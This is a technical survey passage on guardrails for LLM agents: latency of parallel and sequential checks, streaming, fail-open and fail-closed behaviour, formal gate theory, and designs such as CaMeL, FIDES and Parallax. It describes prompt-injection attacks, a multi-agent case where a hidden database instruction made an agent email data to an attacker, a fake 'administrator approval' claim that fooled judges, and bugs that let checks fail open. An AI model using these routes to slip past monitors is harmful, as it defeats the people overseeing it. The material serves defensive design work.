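Suppose a code check takes 1 ms and blocks 0.5% of replies, and two model judges take 600 ms and 500 ms and each block 1% of the replies they read. The table gives the wait for a reply that passes every check and the average machine time over all replies. In the full sequence, the 500 ms judge runs before the 600 ms judge, as the ratio rule requires. The last row shows the earlier 20 ms classifier followed by only the 600 ms judge.

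| Arrangement | Wait for a released reply | Average machine time |
|---|---|---|
| All three in sequence | 1,101 ms | 1,090 ms |
| Code first, then both judges together | 601 ms | 1,096 ms |
| All three in parallel | 600 ms | 1,101 ms |
| Classifier clears 90%, judge reads the rest | 20 ms or 620 ms | 80 ms |

Running the judges in parallel instead of in sequence shortens the customer's wait by half a second and uses 6 ms more machine time. This is well worth doing when most traffic is harmless, because a sequence would run both judges on nearly every reply anyway. Running the code check first adds 1 ms to the wait and avoids both judge calls on the replies it blocks. This is also worth doing, though it saves little.

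The cascade's wait averages 80 ms, but nine in ten customers wait 20 ms and the rest wait 620 ms, longer than they would if the judge read every reply. A team that promises a response time for 95% of replies should therefore plan for 620 ms.

Ünlüyurt's review also covers testing in batches, where each batch has a fixed cost plus a cost for each test in it. A team faces the same problem when it groups checks into parallel steps, because each new step adds a wait. The best grouping is obvious with one very fast check and two slow ones, but it may not be with ten checks of mixed speed.

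Published timings support the example's 1 ms for code. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) measured code-based checks at an average of 0.1 to 0.3 ms per call over 10,000 calls, using a stand-in for the language model. The 20 ms classifier is also realistic. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports medians of 19 to 25 ms, with one call in ten taking longer than about 60 ms. Its classifier outputs a single token (a word or piece of a word), and about 93% of its input is instructions that stay the same for every request. But the small classifier in *Parallax* (2026) took 1.9 seconds, mostly because of start-up overhead. Similar classifiers normally take 10 to 50 ms.

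An estimate of 500 or 600 ms is optimistic for a judge. OpenAI published timings for one of its model-based checks running on several of its 2025 models, with medians from 1.5 seconds for GPT-4.1 mini to 7.4 seconds for GPT-5. GPT-5 mini took 7.1 seconds, so a smaller model is not always much faster. The delay also depends heavily on how much the judge writes. In *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), a judge that gave reasons with its decision took 1.57 seconds per step, while Llama Guard 3, which gave only a verdict, took 0.15 seconds. The agent being checked took 3.75 seconds per step.

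Guardrails classed as "rule-based" can also be slow. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) timed checks on agents that control robots. A guardrail that only matched strings and states took practically no time, and single calls to a fine-tuned model added less than a second per task. The slowest guardrail, at almost 23 seconds, was also classed as rule-based, but it used a language model to reason about every action.

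Average times understate the wait when judges run in parallel, because the customer waits for the slowest judge on each reply. In *Parallax*, the language-model judge took a median of 2.1 seconds, and one call in twenty took more than 3.4 seconds. If two such judges ran in parallel and their delays were independent, nearly one reply in ten would be delayed by more than 3.4 seconds. With five judges, it would be more than one in five.

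### Concurrent checks and cancellation

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding checks to a language model, calls each check a rail. According to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.guardrails.rails_manager*, its newer engine runs rails in sequence by default and stops at the first one that fails. In parallel mode, it starts them all and cancels the rest as soon as one fails. Traefik's *Parallel LLM Guard*, the manual for a gateway component that sits between users and a model, describes the same behaviour. It says that checks run in sequence take the sum of their times, while checks run in parallel take as long as the slowest. The arithmetic is sound, but Traefik gives no measurements.

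Cancellation removes most of the waste in a fully parallel stack. In the example, the code check can reject an output after 1 ms and stop both judges, which cuts the average machine time from 1,101 ms to about 1,095 ms. Cancelling a call frees the shop's own program but may not save money, because an outside provider may already have read the whole prompt and may charge for it.

Cancellation leaves gaps in the log, as a sequential veto does, but the missing verdicts come from whichever checks were slower that time. A team that wants to measure how often its checks miss the same cases should let every check finish on a sample of traffic.

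How much time parallel checks save depends on whether they are mostly waiting or computing. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* recommends running checks in parallel when they mostly wait for an outside service, and warns that this may not help when they keep the local processor busy. Two judge models on one graphics card may also slow each other down.

Checks can also run in sequence when the team believes they run in parallel. NVIDIA's newer engine supports only some built-in rails. If a configuration includes others, the software falls back to the older engine with a warning, unless the team has set it to stop with an error. Traefik's gateway runs checks in parallel only if they are all configured in one component, and it runs separate components one after another.

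Checks can also run in parallel with the main model. NVIDIA's experimental "speculative generation" starts checking the user's message and generating the answer at the same time. If the check flags the message before the answer is ready, the software cancels the answer. If the answer is ready first, the software holds it until the check finishes. Output checks still run on the finished answer. If the input check takes 600 ms and the answer takes 3,000 ms, the user waits 3,000 ms before the output checks instead of 3,600 ms. NVIDIA assumes in its example that 2% of requests are unsafe. Each unsafe request wastes 600 ms of generation, a fifth of an answer, so the waste is about 0.4% of all generation time.

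### Before an irreversible action

A check can safely run alongside work that the system can throw away. Rejecting a finished draft before it is sent wastes only the computing used to write it. The check must finish before any step that can't be undone, such as paying a refund, but it can run alongside all the work before that step.

OpenAI's *Guardrails*, part of the manual for its agent toolkit, shows how a default setting can break this rule. Input guardrails start alongside the agent unless the developer chooses otherwise, and OpenAI warns that the agent may already have used tokens or run tools by the time a guardrail is triggered. If the judge takes 600 ms to check the customer's message and the agent calls the refund tool after 400 ms, the refund goes out 200 ms before the check finishes. The blocking setting prevents this by making the agent wait for the check.

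The final check is safer next to the refund tool, where it can test the actual amount and order number just before payment. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends putting validation next to the tool that causes the side effect, because the broader guardrails don't run everywhere. In a chain of agents, input guardrails run only for the first agent and output guardrails only for the one that gives the final answer, so a refund by an agent in the middle would bypass both. Tool guardrails run on every call to the tool they guard, but OpenAI's toolkit applies them only to tools that developers define as functions, not to its built-in tools for running shell commands or operating a computer.

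A tool call that changes nothing, such as looking up an order's status, can go ahead while the judge is still running, provided the result stays inside the system. Sending the status to the customer should wait until the judge has finished, because the system can't take back a message the customer has read.

### Streaming

Chat products often stream a reply, showing each part as the model writes it. An output check that needs the whole reply then finishes after the customer has read most of it. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes a separate library of ready-made guardrails, which by default waits for all checks to finish before showing the reply. With streaming on, output checks run while the text appears, and OpenAI warns that violating content may show briefly before a check triggers.

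NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming* describes how its software checks a streamed reply in pieces. By default, the software collects 200 tokens and runs the output checks on them and the last 50 tokens of the previous piece. The `stream_first` setting controls whether the customer gets each piece before or after it is checked. By default, the customer gets it before. If a piece then fails a check, the stream stops with an error, but the customer keeps what has already arrived.

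Streaming cut the average wait for the first text from 3.68 seconds to 0.55 seconds over 20 requests to GPT-4o, according to NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output*. NVIDIA describes its timing script as very basic. The test used the default setting, so the 0.55 seconds is the time to the first unchecked text. NVIDIA gives no figure for the safer setting, where the customer also waits for the checks on the first piece.

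Even with the safer setting, each check covers less text than a check on the whole reply would. If the first piece ends halfway through a card number, it can pass its check, and the customer receives the first eight digits. The 50-token overlap lets the next check cover the full number and block the rest, but the customer already has half of it. A judge that reads at most 250 tokens at a time will also miss a promise at the start of a long reply that breaks a condition stated at the end. Larger pieces reduce both problems but delay the first text the customer sees.

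Checking in pieces also multiplies the number of calls. Checking a 1,000-token reply in 200-token pieces takes five calls to each judge, and checking it in 50-token pieces takes twenty. Each call may have to repeat the shop's whole policy.

Other products offer streaming or blocking, but not both. Traefik holds back the entire reply if any check has to read it, so the customer sees nothing until the checks pass. Portkey, another AI gateway, lets the text through and checks the full reply afterwards, so its output checks cannot block a streamed reply, and the application using Portkey has to handle the result. The refund assistant could stream its reply text if the shop accepts the risk of customers seeing unchecked text, but it should hold back the refund amount until the record is complete and has passed all its checks.

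### When a check crashes or times out

A check that fails closed blocks replies whenever it is down. If each of n such checks works 99.9% of the time and outages are independent, all of them work at once 0.999ⁿ of the time. In a 30-day month, outages block replies for about 43 minutes with one check, nearly three hours with four, and more than seven hours with ten.

Judge outages are often correlated, because several judges may call the same provider. Overlapping outages block replies for fewer minutes in total, which is better for a stack that fails closed. They are worse for a stack that fails open, because it can lose all its judges at once, leaving only the code checks.

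Whether to fail open or closed depends on what the check protects. In the earlier example, 100 of 100,000 replies disclose a card number. While the policy judge is down, the card-number pattern keeps running, and it would pass 20 disclosures and 98,901 harmless replies. Failing closed would block almost 5,000 harmless replies for each extra disclosure it stops, so many shops would rather fail open. These shops might well fail closed on refunds, because a wrong payment loses money and few replies contain a refund.

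This calculation assumes that outages don't depend on what a reply contains. If a customer can get the assistant to write a reply so long that the judge times out, a stack that fails open will release that reply every time. *Persona Guardrail* handles oversized inputs separately so that they don't slow the check for everyone else. A shop could also send a person any reply that is too long for its judge.

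A timeout turns a slow check into a failed one, so its length matters as much as whether the stack then fails open or closed. With the judge timings in *Parallax*, a limit of 3.4 seconds would cut off 5% of calls. If the stack fails closed, these timeouts would block more harmless replies than many judges would block by mistake. If it fails open, 5% of replies would go out without that judge's verdict. A limit of 4.8 seconds would cut off 1% of calls. Retrying helps if the delay was random, but less if the reply itself is slow to process. One of Traefik's sample configurations allows a check 30 seconds and two retries. If each attempt gets the full 30 seconds, a customer could wait 90 seconds before the check gives up.

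Software makers handle errors differently. Traefik's parallel component fails closed. If any check returns an error, the component cancels the others and returns a server error, so a fault in a check that only records off-topic messages would also stop the reply. OpenAI's guardrail library has an option that, according to OpenAI, raises an exception when a guardrail fails to run, separately from how the library handles real objections. The shop's own code then has to turn that exception into a block. NVIDIA documents that under load its engine queues requests and rejects new ones when the queue is full. A busy sale could therefore cause refusals even if no check is broken.

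A stack can also fail open because of a small detail in its code. One of the sample guardrails in OpenAI's agent toolkit asks a model whether a reply contains maths. If the model's answer is missing, the code substitutes "false", which counts as no objection. Numeric limits can fail in the same way. In JavaScript, comparing the word "full" with 50 gives false whether the test is "greater than" or "at most", so a rule that blocks refunds greater than 50 would let "full" through. A rule that releases a refund only if it is at most 50 would stop it, even if the schema test that normally catches such a value has failed.

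The shop can hold some actions instead of blocking or releasing them. OpenAI's toolkit can save a run that is waiting for approval and resume it later. If the judge is down for ten minutes, a refund can wait in that state and go out afterwards. For cybersecurity agents, whose actions can do more damage, OpenAI advises failing closed if a review times out or the reviewer is unavailable.

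## Formal results and designs: what code can enforce and what needs a model

Code can enforce a rule exactly only if it can look up every fact the rule depends on. The refund limit depends on one number in the record. A rule against rude replies depends on whether a reply is rude, which no database records, so a model or a person has to judge it. Most stacks need both kinds of check, and connecting them carelessly can lose the certainty that the code provides.

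### Facts on record and matters of judgement

Much of what the shop needs to know about a refund is already in its records. Code can check that the amount is a number no greater than 50 dollars, that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, and that the shop hasn't already refunded it. Code can also check that a proposed action exists, since language models sometimes call tools that don't exist or pass arguments that a tool doesn't have. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) relies on a registry of every real tool and its arguments. The registry is finite and defines which tools exist, so code can reject an unlisted tool without interpreting anything.

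The system can also track the origin of data exactly if it labels each item when it arrives. A bank account number from the shop's customer table gets one label, and a number copied from an email gets another. Checking the label doesn't require judging whether the number looks suspicious.

Tone, intent and support for a claim are harder to check with code. The shop has no table that records whether a reply is rude, whether a customer who asks about the refund limit plans to get round it, or whether the returns policy supports the sentence "this kettle has a lifetime guarantee". Code can only test for signs of these things, such as words from a list, which makes the check a proxy rule.

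*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) gives a typical definition of a code check on an agent, as a function that takes the tool's name, the arguments and the current state of the database and returns "allow" or "reject". It never calls a model or changes anything. A rejection stops the call and gives the agent a reason, and the agent may then try something else. The tested suite has four such checks, and the one that tests eligibility for cancellation accounts for most of the gain in completed tasks.

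An exact rule can still fail if its inputs are wrong or the agent can bypass it. *LEANGUARD* (2026) proves that every tool call its monitor allows satisfies the written policy. The agent therefore can't cause a change the policy forbids, provided that the monitor's facts match the real state of the system and every consequential call goes through the monitor. The shop would break the first condition if its order system stored amounts in cents and the monitor read them as dollars. It would break the second if it added a voucher tool and forgot to connect it to the monitor. The proof also takes the policy as given, so it offers no protection if the shop wrote the wrong limit.

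### Ray's theory of what a gate can enforce

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) works out which policies a deterministic check can enforce in principle. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) cites this result as background to a study of how often checks on agents' actions fail together.

In the theory, a gate decides on each action before it takes effect, because nobody can undo it. The gate receives the actions that have already taken effect, the proposed action, and the answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions. Ray calls this list the oracle interface and assumes, for this part of the theory, that the answers are always right.

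A good gate must be sound, meaning that the actions it releases never break the policy. It must also be transparent, meaning that it never blocks or changes anything in a sequence of actions that would have complied. A gate needs both properties, since it could be sound just by blocking everything or transparent just by releasing everything.

Ray proves that a deterministic gate can meet both requirements if, and only if, the policy has two properties:

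- Every violation happens at a definite step, after which no later action can repair it. Computer scientists call such a policy a safety property.
- The gate can recognise that step from its own memory and the answers it may query. The memory consists of a limited number of stored values and a counter for each key, such as a recipient or an order.

The proof also shows how to build the gate, which tracks the current state, computes the state the proposed action would lead to, and blocks the action if that state is a violation.

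Ray's example is an assistant that sends emails and payments under three policies. One caps the total paid to each recipient per day, another forbids sending anything after the user revokes access, and the third forbids emailing personal information to unapproved recipients. Code can enforce the first two exactly. For the cap, it keeps a daily total for each recipient and blocks any payment that would push the total over the cap. The third depends on whether a text contains personal information, which only a fallible judge can decide.

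The same kind of counter stops five 40-dollar refunds on one order from getting past the refund limit. With a cap of 50 dollars per order, it allows the first and refuses the second, which would bring the total to 80. The counter matters more if the agent can retry after a rejection, because an agent whose 80-dollar refund is rejected may well propose two 40-dollar refunds instead.

Some sensible policies fail the first condition. Suppose the shop requires that a confirmation eventually follows every refund. No step definitely violates this policy, since the confirmation might still come. A gate can't take back a refund it has released if no confirmation arrives, and blocking the refund may interfere with a sequence that would have complied. Software that could hold the refund until the confirmation arrived would solve the problem, but it would be more powerful than a gate. The shop can also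 change the policy to "no refund before its confirmation", which a gate can enforce because any violation happens at a definite step.

Rules can contain mistakes, so a shop might want a program that finds rules that can never fire. Ray proves that no program can do this in general if the rule language has two counters that can go up and down and that rules can test for zero. A program can do it, though perhaps slowly, if counters only go up, each key has its own counters, and each test compares one counter with a fixed number. Spending caps, quotas and revoked permissions fit within these restrictions, so the shop has little reason to use a richer language.

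Once a policy depends on a judge, the guarantee becomes statistical. For any given information about an action, each miss rate has a lowest achievable false alarm rate, and Ray notes that no ensemble or wrapper using the same information can do better. Processing a judge's score with code therefore can't improve the trade-off by itself. Code can help by adding a fact the judge didn't have, such as an order's delivery date.

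Ray's measurements also show that keeping the miss rate low can mean blocking many harmless instructions. Twenty-three judges scored 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents through the text they read. Ray used labelled violations to set cut-offs that would keep misses below a target. At a 5% target, every judge blocked every instruction. At a 10% target, the model Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless instructions.

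These figures probably understate how good the judges are. The set contained only 35 violations, and half of them were used to choose each cut-off. In its standard form, the method needs at least 19 examples to guarantee a 5% miss rate without blocking everything, however good the judge is.

In a separate test, Ray ran an agent with a judge screening its tool calls. A small judge cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, but it blocked 78% of calls, and the share of completed tasks fell from 25% to 18%. A larger judge blocked only 12% of calls, but 30 attacks still succeeded, a reduction that could be due to chance. When Ray compared runs task by task, a few attacks succeeded only with the judge, because a blocked agent then does something different. A team that tests a new check by replaying old logs won't see this effect.

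### Combining code and a model in the refund assistant

The simplest combination is a sequential veto, with the refund limit in front of the judge. *Parallax* uses a more flexible version in which each rule denies an action, allows it, or sends it to a later check. For example, attempts to read the user's login keys are denied immediately, attempts to read a file in the project folder are allowed immediately, and shell commands go on to further checks, as does any action that no rule covers. For the refund assistant, the rules could deny refunds above 50 dollars, allow approved texts with no refund, and send everything else to the judge.

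Code can also prepare the text for a later check. *Parallax* replaces the variables in a shell command with their values before looking for dangerous patterns, so an attacker can't hide a command inside a variable. The shop could convert spelled-out digits to numerals before its card-number check, which would then catch many of the disclosures it now misses.

A second combination uses a model to extract a value and code to test it. This can catch the reply that promises 200 dollars in its text but has only 50 in the refund field. The shop can ask a model to return the promised amount as a number, and code can then compare that number with the refund field and the order total in the database. The comparison is exact, but the model may extract the wrong amount. If it returns 50, the code will pass the reply. The shop can avoid this problem by having code write the refund sentence from the amount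 field, so that the model never states an amount.

Limiting the type of the extracted value also limits what an attacker can do with it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system in which an isolated model reads untrusted text and may return only values of a fixed type. In the paper's example, the agent needs to know whether any recent email asks for a meeting, and the isolated model answers true or false. An attacker who wrote one of the emails can influence that single bit but can't pass a new instruction to the agent.

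Even a one-bit output from the isolated model can cause harm. If the bit indicates whether a customer wants a refund, any customer can make it true by asking for one. The shop therefore needs code to check the other conditions for a refund against its own records, including who placed the order and whether the parcel arrived.

Code can also turn a judge's score into an action. Suppose the score is the probability p that a refund breaks the policy. A bad refund costs the shop the full amount, and blocking a good one costs 5 dollars in staff time. Blocking is cheaper on average if p × amount is greater than (1 − p) × 5, which happens when p is above 5 / (amount + 5). The cut-off is 50% for a refund of 5 dollars and 10% for one of 45 dollars. If staff time becomes more expensive, the shop can update one number in the code without changing the judge.

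This only works if the scores are accurate as probabilities, and they may be far off. In the tests of *Parallax*, a classifier labelled 14 harmless actions as attacks with a confidence of 1.00, so no cut-off could have let them through.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) also uses policies that return the probability of a violation, and argues that these policies must be deterministic so that an auditor can reproduce each decision. A judge that samples its answers doesn't meet this condition. The shop can at least log each score so an auditor can repeat the code's part of the decision.

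Finally, code can enforce a limit that no model verdict can override. *Agentao* (2026) applies its strictest denials before its ordinary rules, so a broad rule allowing a whole class of actions can't override them. *Parallax* goes further and builds the protection of its own configuration files into the compiled program, where no policy file can change it. Running such a limit first saves work, but it would hold just as well if it ran last, because nothing else in the stack can turn its denial into a pass.

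*LEANGUARD* puts the whole decision into one formula:

allow = (at least one permission applies) and (every requirement holds) and (no prohibition applies) and (no error occurred).

The shop could add the judge's verdict to such a formula as either a requirement or a permission. As a requirement, the verdict could block a refund that the code would otherwise allow, but could never allow one that the code blocks. As a permission, it could allow a refund that no other permission covers, unless a prohibition blocks that refund. In both cases, the verdict cannot override the refund limit if the limit is a prohibition.

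The last part of the formula makes the monitor fail closed. *Reason Less, Verify More* does the opposite and lets the tool call go ahead if a check crashes, so that bugs in the checks don't block legitimate work. With that design, the refund limit would be exact only while its code was running properly.

### When a model may remove a block

A cautious team might let a model add blocks but never remove them. This is right for exact rules. If the refund limit blocks a refund, the amount is above 50 dollars, and a model's judgement can't change that. If a model judge could override the limit, any refund above 50 dollars that it approved would go through, and customers would have a reason to try to persuade it.

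If the shop still wants to refund 80 dollars for a broken kettle, the limit is too simple. The shop can add another exact rule, such as a higher limit for orders the warehouse has marked as damaged, or it can send such refunds to a person.

If blocks from proxy rules can never be lifted, many harmless replies may stay blocked. In the earlier example of 100,000 replies, letting the judge lift the card-number pattern's flags would release 959 harmless replies along with 8 disclosures, a trade-off many shops would accept.

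Suppose the shop's judge already reads every reply and can block any of them. If its ordinary verdict also clears the pattern's flags, a reply goes out exactly when the judge passes it, and the pattern has no effect. The pattern is useful only if a flag changes the judge's task, for example if the shop then sets a stricter cut-off or asks the judge specifically whether the sixteen digits are a card number.

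Code may be able to settle that question without a model. The shop can look the number up in its table of parcels and release the reply if it finds a match. Card numbers also end in a check digit calculated from the other digits, and a random sixteen-digit number has the correct check digit only one time in ten. These two tests remove most of the false alarms before the judge reads anything.

The tests of *Parallax* show the benefit of not letting a check with many false alarms make the final decision. With its classifier active on every type of action, the system blocked all 280 attacks but also 18 of 50 harmless actions. The classifier caused 14 of those false alarms. It had learned from examples of malicious text and wrongly flagged ordinary emails and file contents. In the default setting, where seven types of action skip the classifier and go to a language model instead, the system blocked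 none of the 50 harmless actions but missed three attacks.

This supports letting a better check overrule a poor one, but it doesn't directly test confirmation by a model, because the language model replaced the classifier for those actions and the two never had to agree. The unreliable check was also a trained model, while the rules in code raised no false alarms in either setting. Zero false alarms on only 50 harmless actions is compatible with a true rate of almost 6%. One of the three missed attacks was a shell command, which apparently was routed the same way in both settings, so the change probably didn't cause that miss.

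A judge that can lift flags is also a target for manipulation, because the text it reads can influence it. Ray added a short claim that an administrator had given prior approval to the text that judges scored. At a fixed cut-off, this raised the share of violations missed by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. The claim would not have affected a lookup in the parcel table. A shop that lets its judge lift flags should log every flag lifted and look closely at any customer whose replies repeatedly have flags lifted.

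### Designs that put the guarantee in code

Several designs for AI agents enforce their main guarantee in code, so it holds even if the model makes a mistake. Most of them address prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page.

CaMeL uses separate language models to plan a task and to read untrusted text. The first receives the user's request but none of the untrusted text, and writes a short Python program for the task. The second reads the untrusted text, for example to summarise it, but can't call any tools. An interpreter runs the program, records which values came from which sources, and checks a security policy before each tool call. The policy might forbid sending private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

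*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the main guarantee as control-flow integrity, meaning that only trusted information determines the plan and the agent can't leave it. Untrusted text can affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a new step. The security policies are a second layer, because an attacker could still change the data inside a valid plan.

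The guarantee assumes that the user is trustworthy. This suits an assistant that reads its owner's email, where the attacker is whoever sent the message, but not the refund assistant, whose user is a customer and may be the attacker. The shop would have to treat its own instructions as the trusted request and the customer's message as untrusted data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also points out that the interpreter runs a restricted form of Python, and that features such as dynamic typing and exceptions make it hard to prove strong guarantees about where information goes.

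The guarantee also doesn't automatically extend to a group of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. They hid an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinating agent both handled the text as untrusted data, but the coordinator then put the summary in its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent's planning model read the hidden instruction and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker.

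Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends trusted instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. They tested it on their own extension of AgentDojo, with five underlying models and no security policies. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, though the difference was modest for the strongest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that the original single-agent CaMeL was much more secure on AgentDojo than defences that filter tools or mark untrusted text, with a comparatively modest loss of usefulness.

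FIDES lets the agent plan as it goes, but labels all its data. One label records whether the data is trusted and another records who may read it. When the agent combines two items, the result takes the stricter label of each kind, so a summary of one trusted and one untrusted email is untrusted. Before each tool call, code checks the labels against the policy. For example, the policy may allow a payment only if all the data that influenced the decision to make it is trusted.

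After an agent reads even one untrusted email, everything it does normally counts as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing the email in a variable that the planning model can pass to a tool but can't read. The agent can then forward the email without the contents affecting who receives it.

The formal guarantee covers only direct flows of information. An observer may still learn something from the sequence of tools the agent calls. An attacker can also corrupt the content the agent passes along, for example with an email that tells the isolated model to return an empty summary.

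Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo in 2025 with GPT-4o. Against an ordinary agent without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded. Against FIDES, 21 succeeded with its policy checks off and none with them on. The result with checks on depends on correct labels, and the researchers labelled the data favourably by marking a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A shop has to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from. The tests also left out the restriction to fixed output types, so they don't measure its effect.

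The table gives the share of tasks that each system completed when nobody was attacking it.

| System | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, policy checks on | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, policy checks on | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

With checks on for both, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the ordinary agent, and 16 more with OpenAI's o1 model. It completed between a fifth and a half fewer tasks than an agent without any checks, depending on the setting. Many of the banking tasks failed by design, because they required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The policy blocks this to stop attackers from giving instructions through a file, even when the user has a legitimate reason to do so.

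Progent works at a simpler level. Yang describes it as a system of symbolic privileges over tool names and arguments. In the refund assistant, a privilege could allow calls to the refund tool only for amounts up to 50 dollars.

*Parallax* assumes that an attacker already controls the agent. The agent runs in a separate process that can't open files, run commands or call tools. It can only send proposals to a trusted process, which checks them and carries out those that pass. Policy rules come first, then pattern rules and a trained classifier, then a language model, and finally a person. If a check fails to run, the system blocks the action. The language model receives only the proposed action, without the conversation or the task, so it is harder to manipulate but can't tell whether an ambiguous action is part of legitimate work.

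The architecture guarantees that every action goes through the checks, provided that the trusted process is intact, but not that the checks are right. For example, an agent could write a harmful script to a file and then run it. The system would check the script as a file and the run as a command, but no check would examine what the script would do.

*Parallax* (April 2026) sent harmful actions straight to the checks, because the three models tested had refused every attack in trial runs with real agents, leaving the checks nothing to block. The default setting blocked 277 of the 280 attacks. But early runs had revealed missing rules, and the published scores come from a version that closed those gaps and added 17 more patterns. The scores therefore partly reflect how well the rules fit these particular attacks.

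*Parallax* reports that deterministic checks stopped nearly three-quarters of the attacks, but that figure includes the trained classifier, which is a semantic check. The policy rules alone stopped 43 of the 280 attacks. The tests measured false alarms but not how many tasks a working agent could complete, so they don't allow a direct comparison with FIDES on usefulness.

### The case against relying on rules

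Rules only cover cases somebody thought of. In Yang's tests, a set of pattern rules missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in a field it hadn't been written for. The first version of the rules in *Parallax* didn't protect some password and key files, which are obvious targets. Closing such gaps takes continuous work. The developers of a 174-pattern set that Yang tested had added rules whenever a new case revealed a gap.

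This criticism applies mainly to proxy rules. A list of dangerous commands can never be complete, because attackers can always find another way to write one. The criticism applies less to exact rules attached to a tool. The shop has one tool that pays out money, and a handful of rules about the amount, the order and the customer cover most of what can go wrong with it. These rules need changing when the shop changes its refund policy or adds a tool, not whenever an attacker finds a new phrase.

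Exact rules also have drawbacks, as the FIDES results show. Somebody has to label the data, write a policy for every tool, and decide how to handle legitimate tasks that the policy forbids. A team whose agent only drafts text for a person to read may reasonably decide this isn't worth the effort.

The most serious limitation of code checks is that they can't judge what free text says, and adding more rules won't fix this. Even if the refund tool is safe, the assistant can still invent a lifetime guarantee, insult a customer, or give the wrong deadline for returns. The shop depends on its judge or a person to catch these harms, and it can only estimate how often either one fails by testing it on labelled replies.

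## Measurements on labelled cases: do code and model checks miss the same things?

A labelled case is an output or action that someone has already marked as harmful or harmless. Running several checks over the same set of labelled cases gives each check's miss rate and the joint miss rate, which is how often they all miss the same harmful case. In the measurements so far, pattern rules and model judges mostly miss different cases, while model judges often miss the same ones as each other, even when the judges come from different companies. The finding about rules and judges comes mainly from one study, and it is weaker on data from outside that study's project.

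### One set of rules and four judges

Yang ran five checks on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, many of them shell commands. The labels mark 560 actions to block, 379 to allow, and 180 that deserve only a warning. Yang counts misses on the 560 and false alarms on the 379, and leaves out the other 180.

One check is a set of 174 patterns that match dangerous-looking text, so they are proxy rules. The other four are language models acting as judges: GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. The judges read each proposed action without the surrounding conversation. Yang also hid each case's description from them, because 126 of the 560 descriptions of harmful actions contained a word that revealed the answer. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the checks.

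Of the 560 harmful actions, the rules missed 13.4% and Opus missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, about 8 actions would get past both, and 7 did. Haiku also missed 10.5%, so about 6 actions would get past both Haiku and Opus if their errors were independent, but 29 did.

### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang expresses these results as a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent checks, all with the same miss rate, that would produce the observed joint miss rate. For the shared miss rate Yang uses g, the geometric mean of the real checks' miss rates, which for two checks is √(p1·p2). Since n independent checks would jointly miss gⁿ of the harmful actions,

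n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g).

For the rules and Opus, the geometric mean of the miss rates is g = √(0.134 × 0.105) = 0.119, and the joint miss rate is 7/560 = 0.0125. The count is ln(0.0125) / ln(0.119) = 2.06, so the pair does about as well as two independent checks. The same calculation gives 1.32 for Haiku and Opus.

A check in this study could also return "review", which passes the action to a person. Yang's primary scoring, used in the figures above, counts "review" as a catch, while the strict scoring counts it as a miss.

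| Stack | Joint misses of 560, primary | Joint misses of 560, strict | Layers, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules + GPT-5.5 | 2 | 10 | 1.88 |
| Rules + Haiku | 9 | 14 | 1.86 |
| Rules + Opus | 7 | 7 | 2.09 |
| Rules + Sonnet | 10 | 14 | 2.03 |
| Haiku + Opus | 29 | 35 | 1.32 |
| Opus + Sonnet | 49 | 53 | 1.22 |
| GPT-5.5 + Sonnet | 5 | 32 | 1.44 |
| All four judges | 5 | 19 | 1.65 |
| Rules + all four judges | 2 | 2 | 2.77 |

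Under strict scoring, the rules with one judge count as 1.86 to 2.09 layers, compared with 1.22 to 1.44 for any two judges. The median φ is 0.01 for rules-and-judge pairs and 0.43 for pairs of judges. The rules with any single judge let through fewer harmful actions than all four judges together. Under primary scoring, the four judges together do better than the rules with any one Claude model, so this ranking depends on how "review" is scored.

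The layer count has a minimum, because two checks together can't miss more cases than the better one misses alone. The minimum is 1 if their miss rates are equal and higher if they differ. For the rules and Opus, it is 1.06, far below their actual count of 2.06. If one check misses half of all cases and the other misses few, the minimum can be above 1.5, so a count of 1.75 would mean little.

The count also doesn't measure accuracy. Two independent checks that each miss half of all cases count as 2 layers, yet they jointly miss 25%. Most teams would prefer two coupled checks that each miss 5% and jointly miss 2%, even though these count as only 1.3 layers.

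### Solo accuracy and added coverage

Teams usually judge a new check by its own miss rate. Yang tested whether that rate predicts how much the check adds to a stack of three judges, measured by the number of harmful actions it catches that all three judges miss.

Under strict scoring, the three Claude judges all missed the same 32 actions. Adding GPT-5.5 as a fourth judge would catch 13 of them, and adding the rules would catch 28. Across all four possible trios of judges, adding the rules would catch 86 missed actions and adding the fourth judge would catch 22, counting an action once for each trio that misses it. The rules add more even though their own miss rate (13.9%) is slightly higher than the judges' average (13.3%). Under primary scoring the gap is much smaller, 31 to 21, and 22 of the rules' 31 catches come from the all-Claude trio.

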